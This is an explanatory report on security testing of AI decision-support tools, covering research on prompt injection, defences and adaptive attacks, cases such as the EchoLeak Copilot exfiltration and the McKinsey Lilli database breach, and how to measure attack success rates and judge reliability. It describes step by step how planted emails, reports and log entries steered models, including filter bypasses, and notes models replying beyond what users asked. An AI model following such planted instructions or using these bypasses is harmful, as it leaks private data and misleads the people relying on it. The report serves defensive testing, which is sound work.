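Obadinma and Zhu's experiment is mainly a stress test, because they made no particular effort to hide their changes and few real attackers could rename everything in a planning problem. It still matters to military and emergency staff, whose documents are full of code names and abbreviations. A tool that plans well with "bridge" and "truck" may do worse with "Route Amber" and "LMV-3", so testers should use the office's vocabulary.

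### How close the experiments are to fielded tools

None of the four experiments involved a military or emergency planning tool, or a person who could reject the plan. They resemble such tools in different ways.

| Experiment | Like a fielded tool | Unlike a fielded tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Several agents divide the work, and planted text arrives as a document or tool reply | The planted text always reaches the planner |
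| Zang and colleagues | The agent reviews an outsider's document and can look up contrary evidence | The researchers wrote the tools' evidence, and the tasks lead to a judgement on one document, not a schedule of vehicles and routes |
| Luo and colleagues | The agent chooses its own searches, and the attacker doesn't know them in advance | A model wrote the 360 honest pages, the search engine was basic, and the tasks were shopping decisions |
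| Obadinma and Zhu | The model must produce a sequence of valid actions, and a program checks the result | The attacker can rename every part of the problem |

Zang and colleagues came closest to testing commercial products. They tried their attack on six widely used agent systems, including OpenAI's GPTs and its Agents SDK, and it succeeded in 59% to 78% of tasks. But they built the agents on those systems themselves, so the trial doesn't show how well a company's finished agent would resist the attack.

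The percentages shouldn't be applied to a fielded tool, which may have better filters, different documents and an experienced officer, but such a tool is more likely to share the weaknesses behind them. An attacker on the open web has to get a page into the search results before an agent will read it, whereas the flood office invites the haulage firm to send reports and wants the assistant to use them.

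### Defences and the attackers who study them

Most defences look for signs of an attack in the text. A filter may search for instructions addressed to the model, or developers may train the model to ignore instructions in documents. Luo and colleagues tested an injection detector that caught every page containing an instruction and blocked no legitimate pages, but it flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages and raised token use by about 69%. They also tried blocking follow-up searches that strayed too far from the user's question. This reduced the share of runs that searched for the invented measure from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the attacker's product still came first in 20% of runs, the same as before.

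Telling the agent to check claims against several sources helped more, cutting the attack's success rate from 20% to 8.8%. But when there was no attack, the agent named the best product in 86.2% of runs, down from 100%, mostly because it declined to name any. A flood office planning food deliveries would not want an assistant that reports conflicting evidence and leaves the plan blank.

Luo and colleagues' own defence labels pages that the agent found only by following up an idea from a single website, and instructs the agent not to base its conclusion on them. The attack's success rate fell to 15%, with no loss of quality in clean runs. When they put the invented measure on two websites, the defence reduced the success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

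Their second attempt is an example of an adaptive attack, in which the attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to suit it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are requests that get a model to drop its safety rules. Developers must choose a defence before deploying it, and attackers then have time to look for a way around it. Testing a filter against a list of old attacks mostly shows whether it recognises those attacks. A penetration tester should therefore know which defences the tool uses and have time to work against them, even if the first attempts all fail.

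### The argument that injection may be permanent

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that better filters can solve the problem. They judge an agent's actions using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether it is right to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a doctor may properly share a patient's diagnosis with another doctor but not with an employer.

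The argument has three premises. First, the right action depends on facts about the situation, such as who made a request and who approved it. Second, an attacker can lie about any of these facts in a way that would make the request proper if the lie were true. Third, the agent cannot independently check the facts when it has to decide. An honest message and a dishonest one can then be identical, so a fixed rule has to treat them alike and will either let some attacks through or block some honest requests.

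They add that an attacker can tell the truth about the sender and the request and still mislead the agent about whether an action is worthwhile. In their example, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client is about to leave. If the client exists, confirming the meeting helps the user. Similarly, the flood office might receive a report that an engineer reinspected the old bridge this morning and raised its limit to 15 tonnes. If the office believes a false report, a truck could end up in the river, but ignoring a true one would delay the town's food.

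To test current defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause. In one email of each pair, the clause falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter from Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at picking out the emails with the false claim, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

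They also gave the emails to Llama-3.3-70B and to a version of it trained to resist injection. The user had asked only for a summary, so neither model should have replied to any of them. Of the emails with the false claim, the ordinary model replied to 54.0% and the specially trained one to 88.2%. The false claim made little difference, since the models replied to 49.8% and 85.1% of the emails without it. Most of the failure came from both models doing more than the user had asked, even when they weren't deceived, so the results are weaker evidence against the training than they appear.

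In a separate, more relevant experiment, an automated attacker that varied the supposed facts of the situation succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant. Fixed attacks had succeeded less than 1% of the time.

The third premise is the weakest. If an office telephones the engineer, or accepts new weight limits only through the engineer's login, honest and dishonest reports no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves want developers to build ways of verifying such facts. They also describe their argument as informal, and it doesn't show how many attacks would get through or how many honest requests a strict rule would block. The argument is strongest where checking is impossible or too slow, as it is for much of what partners send during a flood.

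### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Even if nobody can reliably stop a model from being misled, developers can limit the consequences. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. They propose narrower agents, designed so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects.

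CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, takes a similar approach. It fixes the order of operations before the model reads any untrusted data, and restricts what that data can influence. In the flood office, the software could set the sequence in advance, so that the assistant reads the reports, calls the route calculator, drafts three plans and stops. A planted instruction to message a driver would have no effect, because the sequence has no step for sending messages.

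This approach makes the assistant less flexible. If a report shows that the road has collapsed, the assistant can't add a search for boats unless somebody planned for one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an agent cut off from outside content would also ignore a genuine approval. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences in their survey and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Defences that control an agent's actions used up to three times the normal computing resources, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Older benchmarks tend to hide the loss of flexibility because the user's request already contains everything the agent needs, so a defence can discard outside information and still score well.

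Designs like CaMeL have a more basic limitation when used in planning tools. Luo and colleagues argue that they can protect actions such as sending a report, but not the direction of the research, because a research agent is useful only if it changes its plan in response to what it reads. Zang and colleagues tested CaMeL against their attack and found it the best of six defences, but the attack still succeeded in 53% of tasks when the attacker had limited access to the target, and in 49% with no access. The attack didn't need a forbidden action because the agent was built to make recommendations and the attacker only wanted a favourable one.

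A decision-support tool that can't send orders already follows much of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle, but the false bridge limit can still get into the plan. Protecting the plan's content requires other, less developed measures. Zang and colleagues deleted the agent's reasoning and provisional conclusions after each round, keeping only the completed and remaining steps, the tool calls and the evidence. In one agent design, attack success fell from 82% to 35% for the attacker with limited access, and from 73% to 28% for the attacker with none. They call the results preliminary and did not report an attack redesigned to get around this defence.

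The flood office could also set its criteria before the assistant reads any partner's report. The duty officer might require 18 tonnes a day and no truck heavier than a bridge's inspected limit, and an ordinary program could check every draft against both. The check would catch a plan that sent a 14-tonne truck over the old bridge, but not one that overlooked the boats.

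## What security tests of deployed and prototype tools have found

The experiments on planning attacks used tools that researchers had built or configured themselves. Owners rarely publish security tests of the tools their staff use, but some details of five cases from 2024 to 2026 are public. They involve an Army command platform, commercial models considered for military medicine, similar models giving medical advice, and two office assistants. The testers used methods too different for their results to be combined, and only the two office cases include an outsider's attack on a finished product.

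### The Army's NGC2 command platform

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, gives US soldiers and commanders a shared live picture of a battle by connecting sensors, vehicles and units. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril says it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

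On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, assessed its security in an internal memo. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reported that Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain lasting, undetected access. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the platform kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had never assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still to be examined. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli criticising "a rush to get capabilities into the system"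 without real oversight.

This was a security review rather than a full penetration test. Chiulli listed missing controls and flawed code, but the published accounts don't describe anyone using these weaknesses to break in. The counts of more than 200 flaws resemble the output of a vulnerability scan, in which some matches usually prove harmless. The open access is more serious because it lets users read everything without breaking in. Without logs, the Army also couldn't have found out afterwards what a spy with a valid account had copied. In the flood office, the same two faults would let any clerk halve the water ration in the stored guidance with no record of who did it.

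Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform, but the open access affected the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Stone that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. These replies are plausible, since prototype reviews are meant to find such problems early, but none came with a published retest.

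The Washington Times (2025) reported that, by December, Congress was considering withholding half the programme's development money until it had proof that the system worked. The Army moved NGC2 from prototyping to delivery in June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that the platform held more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in August 2026. Army officials said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the platform, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the platform's defences over the previous year. During a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators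 checked whether an attacker had taken it over.

These measures address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications. It is less clear who can now open which data. Army leaders named access management a priority soon after the memo, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, but the officials who spoke to Axios gave no results for it. They also gave none for hostile reports or misled models, although Axios lists inaccurate AI output among the platform's dangers.

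### The military medicine exercise

In autumn 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office tested three popular language models for two possible uses in military medicine: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with more than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. In January 2025, officials announced that the exercise had found over 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*.

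That is about four findings per participant, but it is little guide to how often the models fail, because officials did not publish the number of attempts. If the participants held 8,000 conversations, one in ten produced a finding, compared with one in a hundred if they held 80,000. There may also be fewer separate faults than findings, since 50 clinicians who noticed the same wrong dose could have filed 50 findings.

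The announcement gave one total for all three models and both uses, counted vulnerabilities and biases together, and didn't grade the findings by severity. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy and one that describes a patient as "difficult" might each have counted as one finding. More participants or longer sessions would have raised the total without any change in the models. The word "potential" suggests that some findings were still unconfirmed.

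The exercise shows that people with medical knowledge could produce many worrying examples from leading models of 2024. The examples are more useful than their total number, since officials planned to turn them into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools. Matthew Johnson, who led the pilot for the Pentagon, valued it for "generating a mass of testing data". Officials announced no fixes to the models, which belonged to their suppliers, and the military was still working out its policy on such tools.

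Commercial models have since reached far more military users through the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports more than 1.7 million users since December 2025. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, both accredited to handle controlled unclassified information, and it intends ChatGPT to support planning and logistics, among other work. Accreditation gives outsiders no findings to examine, and no official security test of the platform appears to be public. The nearest recent official test covered the public chatbots. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. That test examined what a malicious user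 can get from a chatbot, so it reveals little about whether a spy could plant a document that misleads a military planner.

### Planted medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues did record every attempt in a smaller medical study, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025). They scripted conversations between a patient and a language model for 12 medical situations, using three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

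Each conversation had six turns. In the third, when the patient asked about treatment, the researchers' own code added a hidden instruction to the patient's message. Some instructions matched a product to the patient's condition, such as red ginseng for diabetes. Others cited invented studies or guidelines to support a dangerous drug, including one that recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea. Lee and colleagues ran each situation three times per model with the hidden instruction and three times without it, for a total of 216 conversations.

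The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with four of the 108 conversations without an attack. Of the three models, only Claude 3 Haiku resisted any attacks. It did so six times, including in all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide. When the patient then asked whether the treatment was safe, the model's advice still favoured it in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. Even without an attack, 10 of the 36 conversations about opioids ended with mildly inappropriate advice.

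The overall rate is more reliable than the study's breakdown by severity. The study lists five scenarios with extremely high harm, which would make 45 attacked conversations, but its results include only 36.

Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide case on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacking each model in five runs. This time, their code imitated malicious software in the patient's browser and added the hidden instruction to the first message. The attack succeeded in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini, and in four on Claude. In the other run, Claude began to follow the instruction and then corrected itself. Five runs per model are too few to rank them, but they show that these newer models were also vulnerable.

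In both experiments, the attacker could already rewrite the patient's message. Software with that much control over a browser could often change the answer on the screen too, without misleading the model. The 94.4% measures how readily the models followed planted text once they received it, not how often an outsider could deliver it. Lee and colleagues point out that such text could also arrive in medical records or retrieved documents, but they didn't test those routes. They also tested the models directly, without a hospital's software or a clinician who could reject the advice.

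They report no reply or fix from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Their main request is that regulators require adversarial testing. In their view, American and European rules on medical software focus on bias and normal operation, so a product can pass without anyone testing how it withstands attacks.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from an employee's emails and files and helps draft documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal information through Copilot by sending the employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The attacker needed no password and could not ask Copilot anything.

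The email contained instructions worded as a normal request to the employee who received it, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work matter, retrieval could place the email in the model's input along with internal files. The model then followed the instructions and put private details into a web address in its answer. A second Microsoft filter was meant to remove links to outside sites, but it missed one way of writing them.

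The employee's program then automatically tried to load the address as a picture. Another safeguard allowed pictures only from approved sites, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list. The private details reached the attacker's server as part of the address. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything, though the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email.

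Copilot could not send emails by itself, but in this attack, displaying its answer was enough to pass secrets to an outsider. The flood assistant could have the same problem if its drafts load map images from outside addresses. A planted report might make it add a resident's medical details to one of those addresses. Loading the image would then send the details out of the office before the duty officer had read the draft.

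*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, and that customers did not need to do anything. There was no evidence that criminals had used it, so when Reddy and Gujral call it the first known prompt injection to steal data from a product in real use, they are describing a demonstration by researchers.

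Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. According to The Decoder, it rolled out a first fix in April 2025, but new problems appeared in May. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* instead reports that the April fix was ready but Microsoft delayed it because of those problems. Microsoft reportedly first tried and failed to block the attack's routes in each affected program. Its later changes reportedly include an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Reddy and Gujral note that this makes the tool less useful because it may ignore relevant information.

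The programmer Simon Willison had already seen the general pattern in about a dozen products. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, he traces it to tools that can read private data, take in text from outsiders and send data out. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824* record two further Copilot flaws from 2026 that could expose information. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated both.

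### McKinsey's internal assistant

Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, answers employees' questions from more than 100,000 of the firm's documents and handles over 500,000 requests a month. On 28 February 2026, the start-up CodeWall directed an AI agent at Lilli from outside with no login. CodeWall sells automated security testing, so its own account of the test, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, also serves as an advertisement.

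The agent found public documentation for more than 200 entry points to Lilli's software, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 was open to SQL injection because the programmers had protected the values that users sent to the database but not the names of the fields that held them. After 15 attempts guided by the database's error messages, the agent began to receive real data. CodeWall claims that within two hours the agent could read and change the entire production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages and details of 728,000 files. A separate fault let the agent read individual employees' search histories.

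The same database held Lilli's standing instructions. CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten them to alter financial advice or remove safety rules for everyone who used the tool. It doesn't claim to have changed any. It also warns that such a change "leaves no log trail". That is too general, because a database can record changes if its owner sets it up to, but many owners may not think to monitor a paragraph of instructions.

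McKinsey told The Stack, a technology news site, that it had confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within hours. It added that an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data or confidential client information. This seems to conflict with CodeWall's description of tens of millions of exposed messages about strategy and client work. Both could be true if the agent counted most of the records without opening them, and CodeWall says it looked at no more than it needed to. The evidence for the scale of the access comes from CodeWall's own account.

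CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March, and the next day McKinsey closed all the unprotected entry points, blocked the public documentation and took a development version offline. CodeWall says it verified the repairs to the entry points. It published its account on 9 March, after McKinsey's staff had read and amended it.

Whether this was a penetration test depends on what counts as permission. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that his company considered McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws to be explicit authorisation. McKinsey had not agreed a scope or a stopping rule for this attack, and Price asked for legal protection when he reported the results. An organisation that publishes such a policy should therefore specify whether automated agents may test its systems and what they must do when they reach real data.

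Price also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used free scanner missed it too. McKinsey didn't address this in its statement, and Price has a product to sell. Still, the claim is believable because a test that covers the usual places for SQL injection could easily overlook field names.

### Old faults and new ones

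Reddy and Gujral match each step of the Copilot attack to OWASP's list for language models and to its older list for websites. Most steps fit both lists, so the labels do little to separate old faults from new ones. The table therefore sorts the five cases by whether the fault would remain if the owner replaced the language model with a conventional search program.

| Case | Ordinary software faults | Faults peculiar to language models | What an attacker could gain |
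|---|---|---|---|
| NGC2 | Open access, missing logs, outside applications with flawed code | None in the published findings | Potentially all the data on the platform, starting from one account |
| Military medicine | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Unknown |
| Medical advice | None tested; the attacker is assumed to control the patient's messages | The model follows planted instructions and accepts invented evidence | Dangerous advice to a patient |
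| Copilot | A gap in the link filter, automatic loading of pictures, an approved service that passed on requests | The model follows instructions in an email | Private data that the employee could read |
| Lilli | Entry points without a login, SQL injection, access to other people's records | None needed to get in | By CodeWall's account, the whole database and the assistant's standing instructions |

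Ordinary software faults gave the attacker more than faults in the model did. In Lilli, they were enough to expose the whole database, and would have been even if the platform had contained no AI. The Copilot attack needed both kinds of fault. Nothing would have leaked if the model had ignored the email. Blocking the address in the surrounding software would also have kept the private details on the employee's screen, although the model would still have followed the instructions.

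The language model's weakness gave the Copilot attacker an unusually easy start, since anyone can send an email. In Lilli, the model increased the damage that an old kind of fault could do. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called the Lilli flaws classic software failures "that just happened to reach an AI system", but he thought the writable instructions were a new kind of risk. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* similarly stresses that keeping the instructions in an ordinary database turned a well-known flaw into a way to manipulate the assistant. An attacker who can edit those instructions can influence the advice the firm's staff receive, as well as copy its files.

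Five cases are too few to show how common each kind of fault is, and testers mostly find the faults they look for. Chiulli's published findings concern access and code, and Lee and colleagues tested only the models' answers. Nobody has reported planting a false document in NGC2 or Lilli to see whether the advice changed, so the table probably understates the faults specific to language models.

The two kinds of fault also differ in how easily an owner can repair them. McKinsey closed its entry points within a day or so of hearing about them, because programmers have known for decades how to require a login and stop SQL injection. Microsoft took about five months, although it probably spent some of that time coordinating changes across several products. A flood office that can fund one week of testing should probably use most of the week to test accounts, permissions and logs. It should keep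 at least a day for sending the assistant a false bridge report, because fixing faults in those areas would not stop one.

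## Measuring how often an attack succeeds

If a tester spends a day sending false bridge reports to the flood assistant, some of its drafts will probably route 14-tonne trucks over the old bridge and others will avoid it. The model can answer the same input differently each time, retrieval may rank the report lower once newer documents arrive, and the supplier may have changed the model since the day before.

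An attack that works once may well fail the next time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a rerun of 2,679 successful attacks from the public competition it covers. Many failed even against the model they had originally misled, although reruns on Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time.

A single refusal does not show that an attack will always fail. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Meta's Llama 2 fifty harmful requests in their original wording. When the model answered each request once, a second language model acting as judge found no harmful answers. When it answered each request 100 times, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A finding should therefore include the success rate, the number of runs and the set-up, including what counted as success.

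### The rate and its margin of error

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, under a stated set-up. In the bridge case, 7 dangerous drafts in 20 runs give a rate of 35%. Another 20 runs might easily produce 5 or 9, and a confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance. A common approximation for a 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

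where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of runs. For 7 successes in 20 runs, the margin is 21 percentage points, so the interval runs from 14% to 56%. If the tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With 70 successes in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to between 28% and 42%.

When every attempt fails, the approximation wrongly gives a margin of zero, even after a single run. The tester can instead work out how high the true rate could be before so many failures in a row became surprising. If each try succeeds with chance p, then n independent tries all fail with chance (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 300 tries, this chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 straight failures still allow a true rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Twenty straight failures in the bridge case would allow a rate of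 up to about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

Automated attackers also add variation to the results. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compares four language models that each made 100 attempts to break into the same deliberately vulnerable services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fully exploited them in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. An outage at the supplier cut short all 39 of Claude's unsuccessful runs. A single test with the Qwen model would have had a three-in-four chance of falling short of full exploitation.

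### What many tries add up to

A real attacker can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. At 1% per try, 500 tries give 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. So the tester's 300 failures can't rule out a weakness that a persistent attacker would almost certainly find.

| Chance per try | 20 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
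|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The threat model determines which column matters. A haulage employee who sends one report a day would need more than 16 months to make 500 tries, and somebody at the office would probably notice a run of odd bridge limits. A stranger attacking a public web server can make 500 requests in minutes, and each one may leave text in a log that an AI tool later summarises.

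### Where the sums fail

The formula holds only if every try has the same chance of success, independently of the others. Suppose the tester measures an average success rate of 1% across many versions of the false report, but half of the versions never work and the other half work 2% of the time. An attacker who picks one version at random and sends it 500 times succeeds in only about 50% of cases, because resending a version that never works doesn't help. Applying the formula to the 1% average would give 99%.

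*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measures how repeated attempts raise an attack's chance of success on a very small Qwen model. If tries were independent, an attack that worked about half the time would succeed at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. The estimate for resending one prompt ten times is 93.6%, with an interval from 82% to 99%. The paper calls repeated attempts "close to independent", but the test included only two samples per prompt, which is little data for measuring how similar repeated tries are.

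Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that an average success rate can hide how much repeated tries help an attacker. They tested Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests, changing the settings that control how much its responses vary. The average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most settings. But when the settings allowed more variation, more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries, because many that had almost no chance of succeeding on a single try now had a small one.

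A tester who knows that tries are related can calculate an interval that accounts for this. In *Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study of a model that may only choose from a fixed list of actions, the main experiments involved 54,060 calls. Many calls shared the same attacker's goal or the same user's situation, so they were not 54,060 separate pieces of evidence. To calculate the intervals, the researchers drew new samples of whole goals and situations 10,000 times and measured how much the results changed. The flood office's tester could do the same with different bridges and wordings of the report.

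An interval around a measured success rate doesn't account for attacks unlike any the tester tried. In the competition with the 2,679 reruns, one participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, based on a template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A count of failures before that participant found the template would have suggested a low chance of success per try, but the chance rose sharply afterwards. Adaptive attackers have similarly broken defences whose developers had measured an attack success rate of 0%.

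### A test of a security-log summariser

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* examines the kind of log summariser that security operations centres use. The simulated attacker hid an instruction in a label that a browser sends with an ordinary web request. The server logged the label, and the summariser retrieved the log entry. The attack counted as successful if the summary told the analyst to contact the attacker's email address.

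The researchers ran each of five open models of modest size 50 times under each of nine conditions. Of the 2,250 runs, 362 (16.1%) ended in a breach. The conditions differed in how many log entries the collection held and how the attacker planted the instruction. In the "disguised" version, the attacker surrounded the instruction with the kind of language an analyst would search for.

| Log entries | One planted entry | Repeated planted entries | Disguised planted entry |
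|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% (always retrieved) | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% (always retrieved) | 0% (always retrieved) |

Two of the nine conditions produced 290 of the 362 breaches. The overall rate of 16.1% therefore depends mostly on how many small and large collections the researchers chose to include. Leaving out the three conditions with 100 entries would raise it to 23.9%. For a security team that asks for a summary of a quiet night with ten log entries, the top row is the most relevant.

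Success rates also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, the attack succeeded in 26.4% of runs with Qwen 2.5 7B, 26.0% with Mistral 7B, 13.8% with Llama 3.1 8B, 11.8% with Gemma 2 9B and 2.4% with Phi-3 Mini. In both of the most dangerous conditions, Qwen followed the planted instruction in all 50 runs. Phi-3 Mini's low rate doesn't make it the best choice, since a model that follows instructions poorly may also write poor summaries.

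In an earlier version of the test, a model that resisted the attack got the same result as one that never received it. The Emerging Evaluations Project therefore began recording how often the planted entry was retrieved. The entry was never retrieved in two conditions, so the 500 runs in those conditions don't show whether the models would resist the attack. Excluding those runs raises the overall attack success rate to 20.7%.

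In every condition marked in the table, retrieval also succeeded in either all runs or none, probably because each condition used one fixed collection of logs. If so, the 250 runs in a condition tested the models 250 times but the search step only once. This would explain why the disguised entry was, oddly, easier to find among 100 entries than among 50, a result that a different collection of 50 might have reversed.

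### Two public competitions

Much larger tests have used people as attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 language models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The competition simulated 44 workplaces. In one of them, participants had to persuade a medical clerk's AI assistant to reveal another patient's records.

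That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the organisers reported an attack success rate of 12.7% because they divided by the number of user sessions. They also reported 100%, since participants eventually made every model misbehave in every way the competition targeted. All three figures are correct, but the first is closest to the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The 100% figure shows only that enough people with enough time found at least one attack that worked for each targeted behaviour on each model.

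Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. This gap supports devoting more of a planning tool's test to the documents it reads than to its input box.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks for a benchmark and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. A single query led to a rule violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten queries the rate was close to 100% for most models. The selected attacks had already worked before, so these rates are much higher than a newcomer would achieve.

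*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* covers a 2026 successor, which tested only attacks hidden in outside material. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

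The drop in the success rate of hidden attacks from 27.1% in the earlier competition to 3.2% in the later one does not mean they became nine times harder. The first figure is a share of sessions and the second a share of attempts. The later competition also used different models, and most attacks had to stay hidden from the user to count.

The later competition has narrow confidence intervals. For agents that call other software, the attack success rate was 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. This precision is misleading for any other group of attackers, because a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes and people could reuse attacks that had worked. Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so the organisers treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to work. The haulage employee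 would know much less about the flood assistant.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

People cannot read 1.8 million conversations, so most large tests rely on an automated judge. The judge may be a keyword search, a classifier (a model trained to sort replies into harmful and harmless), or a general language model with written instructions. In the 2025 competition, an automated judge made the first decision and participants could appeal to human experts. Appeals would mainly have corrected cases where the judge marked a successful attack as a failure, because participants had little reason to challenge a success it had wrongly granted.

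The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a less common language, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A word search that counted any reply without a refusal as a success gave a rate of 96.0%. A language model that checked whether the reply contained useful harmful content gave a rate of 2.7%. The researchers also read 50 replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

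Researchers measure two kinds of error that judges make. Precision is the share of replies marked as successful attacks that really were. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge found. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. The specialised classifier had a precision of 84% and a recall of 97%, so it missed few successful attacks but overstated the success rate. The three general models had a precision of 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

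The general models were also easy to mislead. When Gao put a polite refusal in front of an otherwise unchanged harmful reply, the models reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. Gao used small open models and did not tune their instructions, so a stronger judge would probably do better. A tester should still check any judge against a sample of human-labelled replies.

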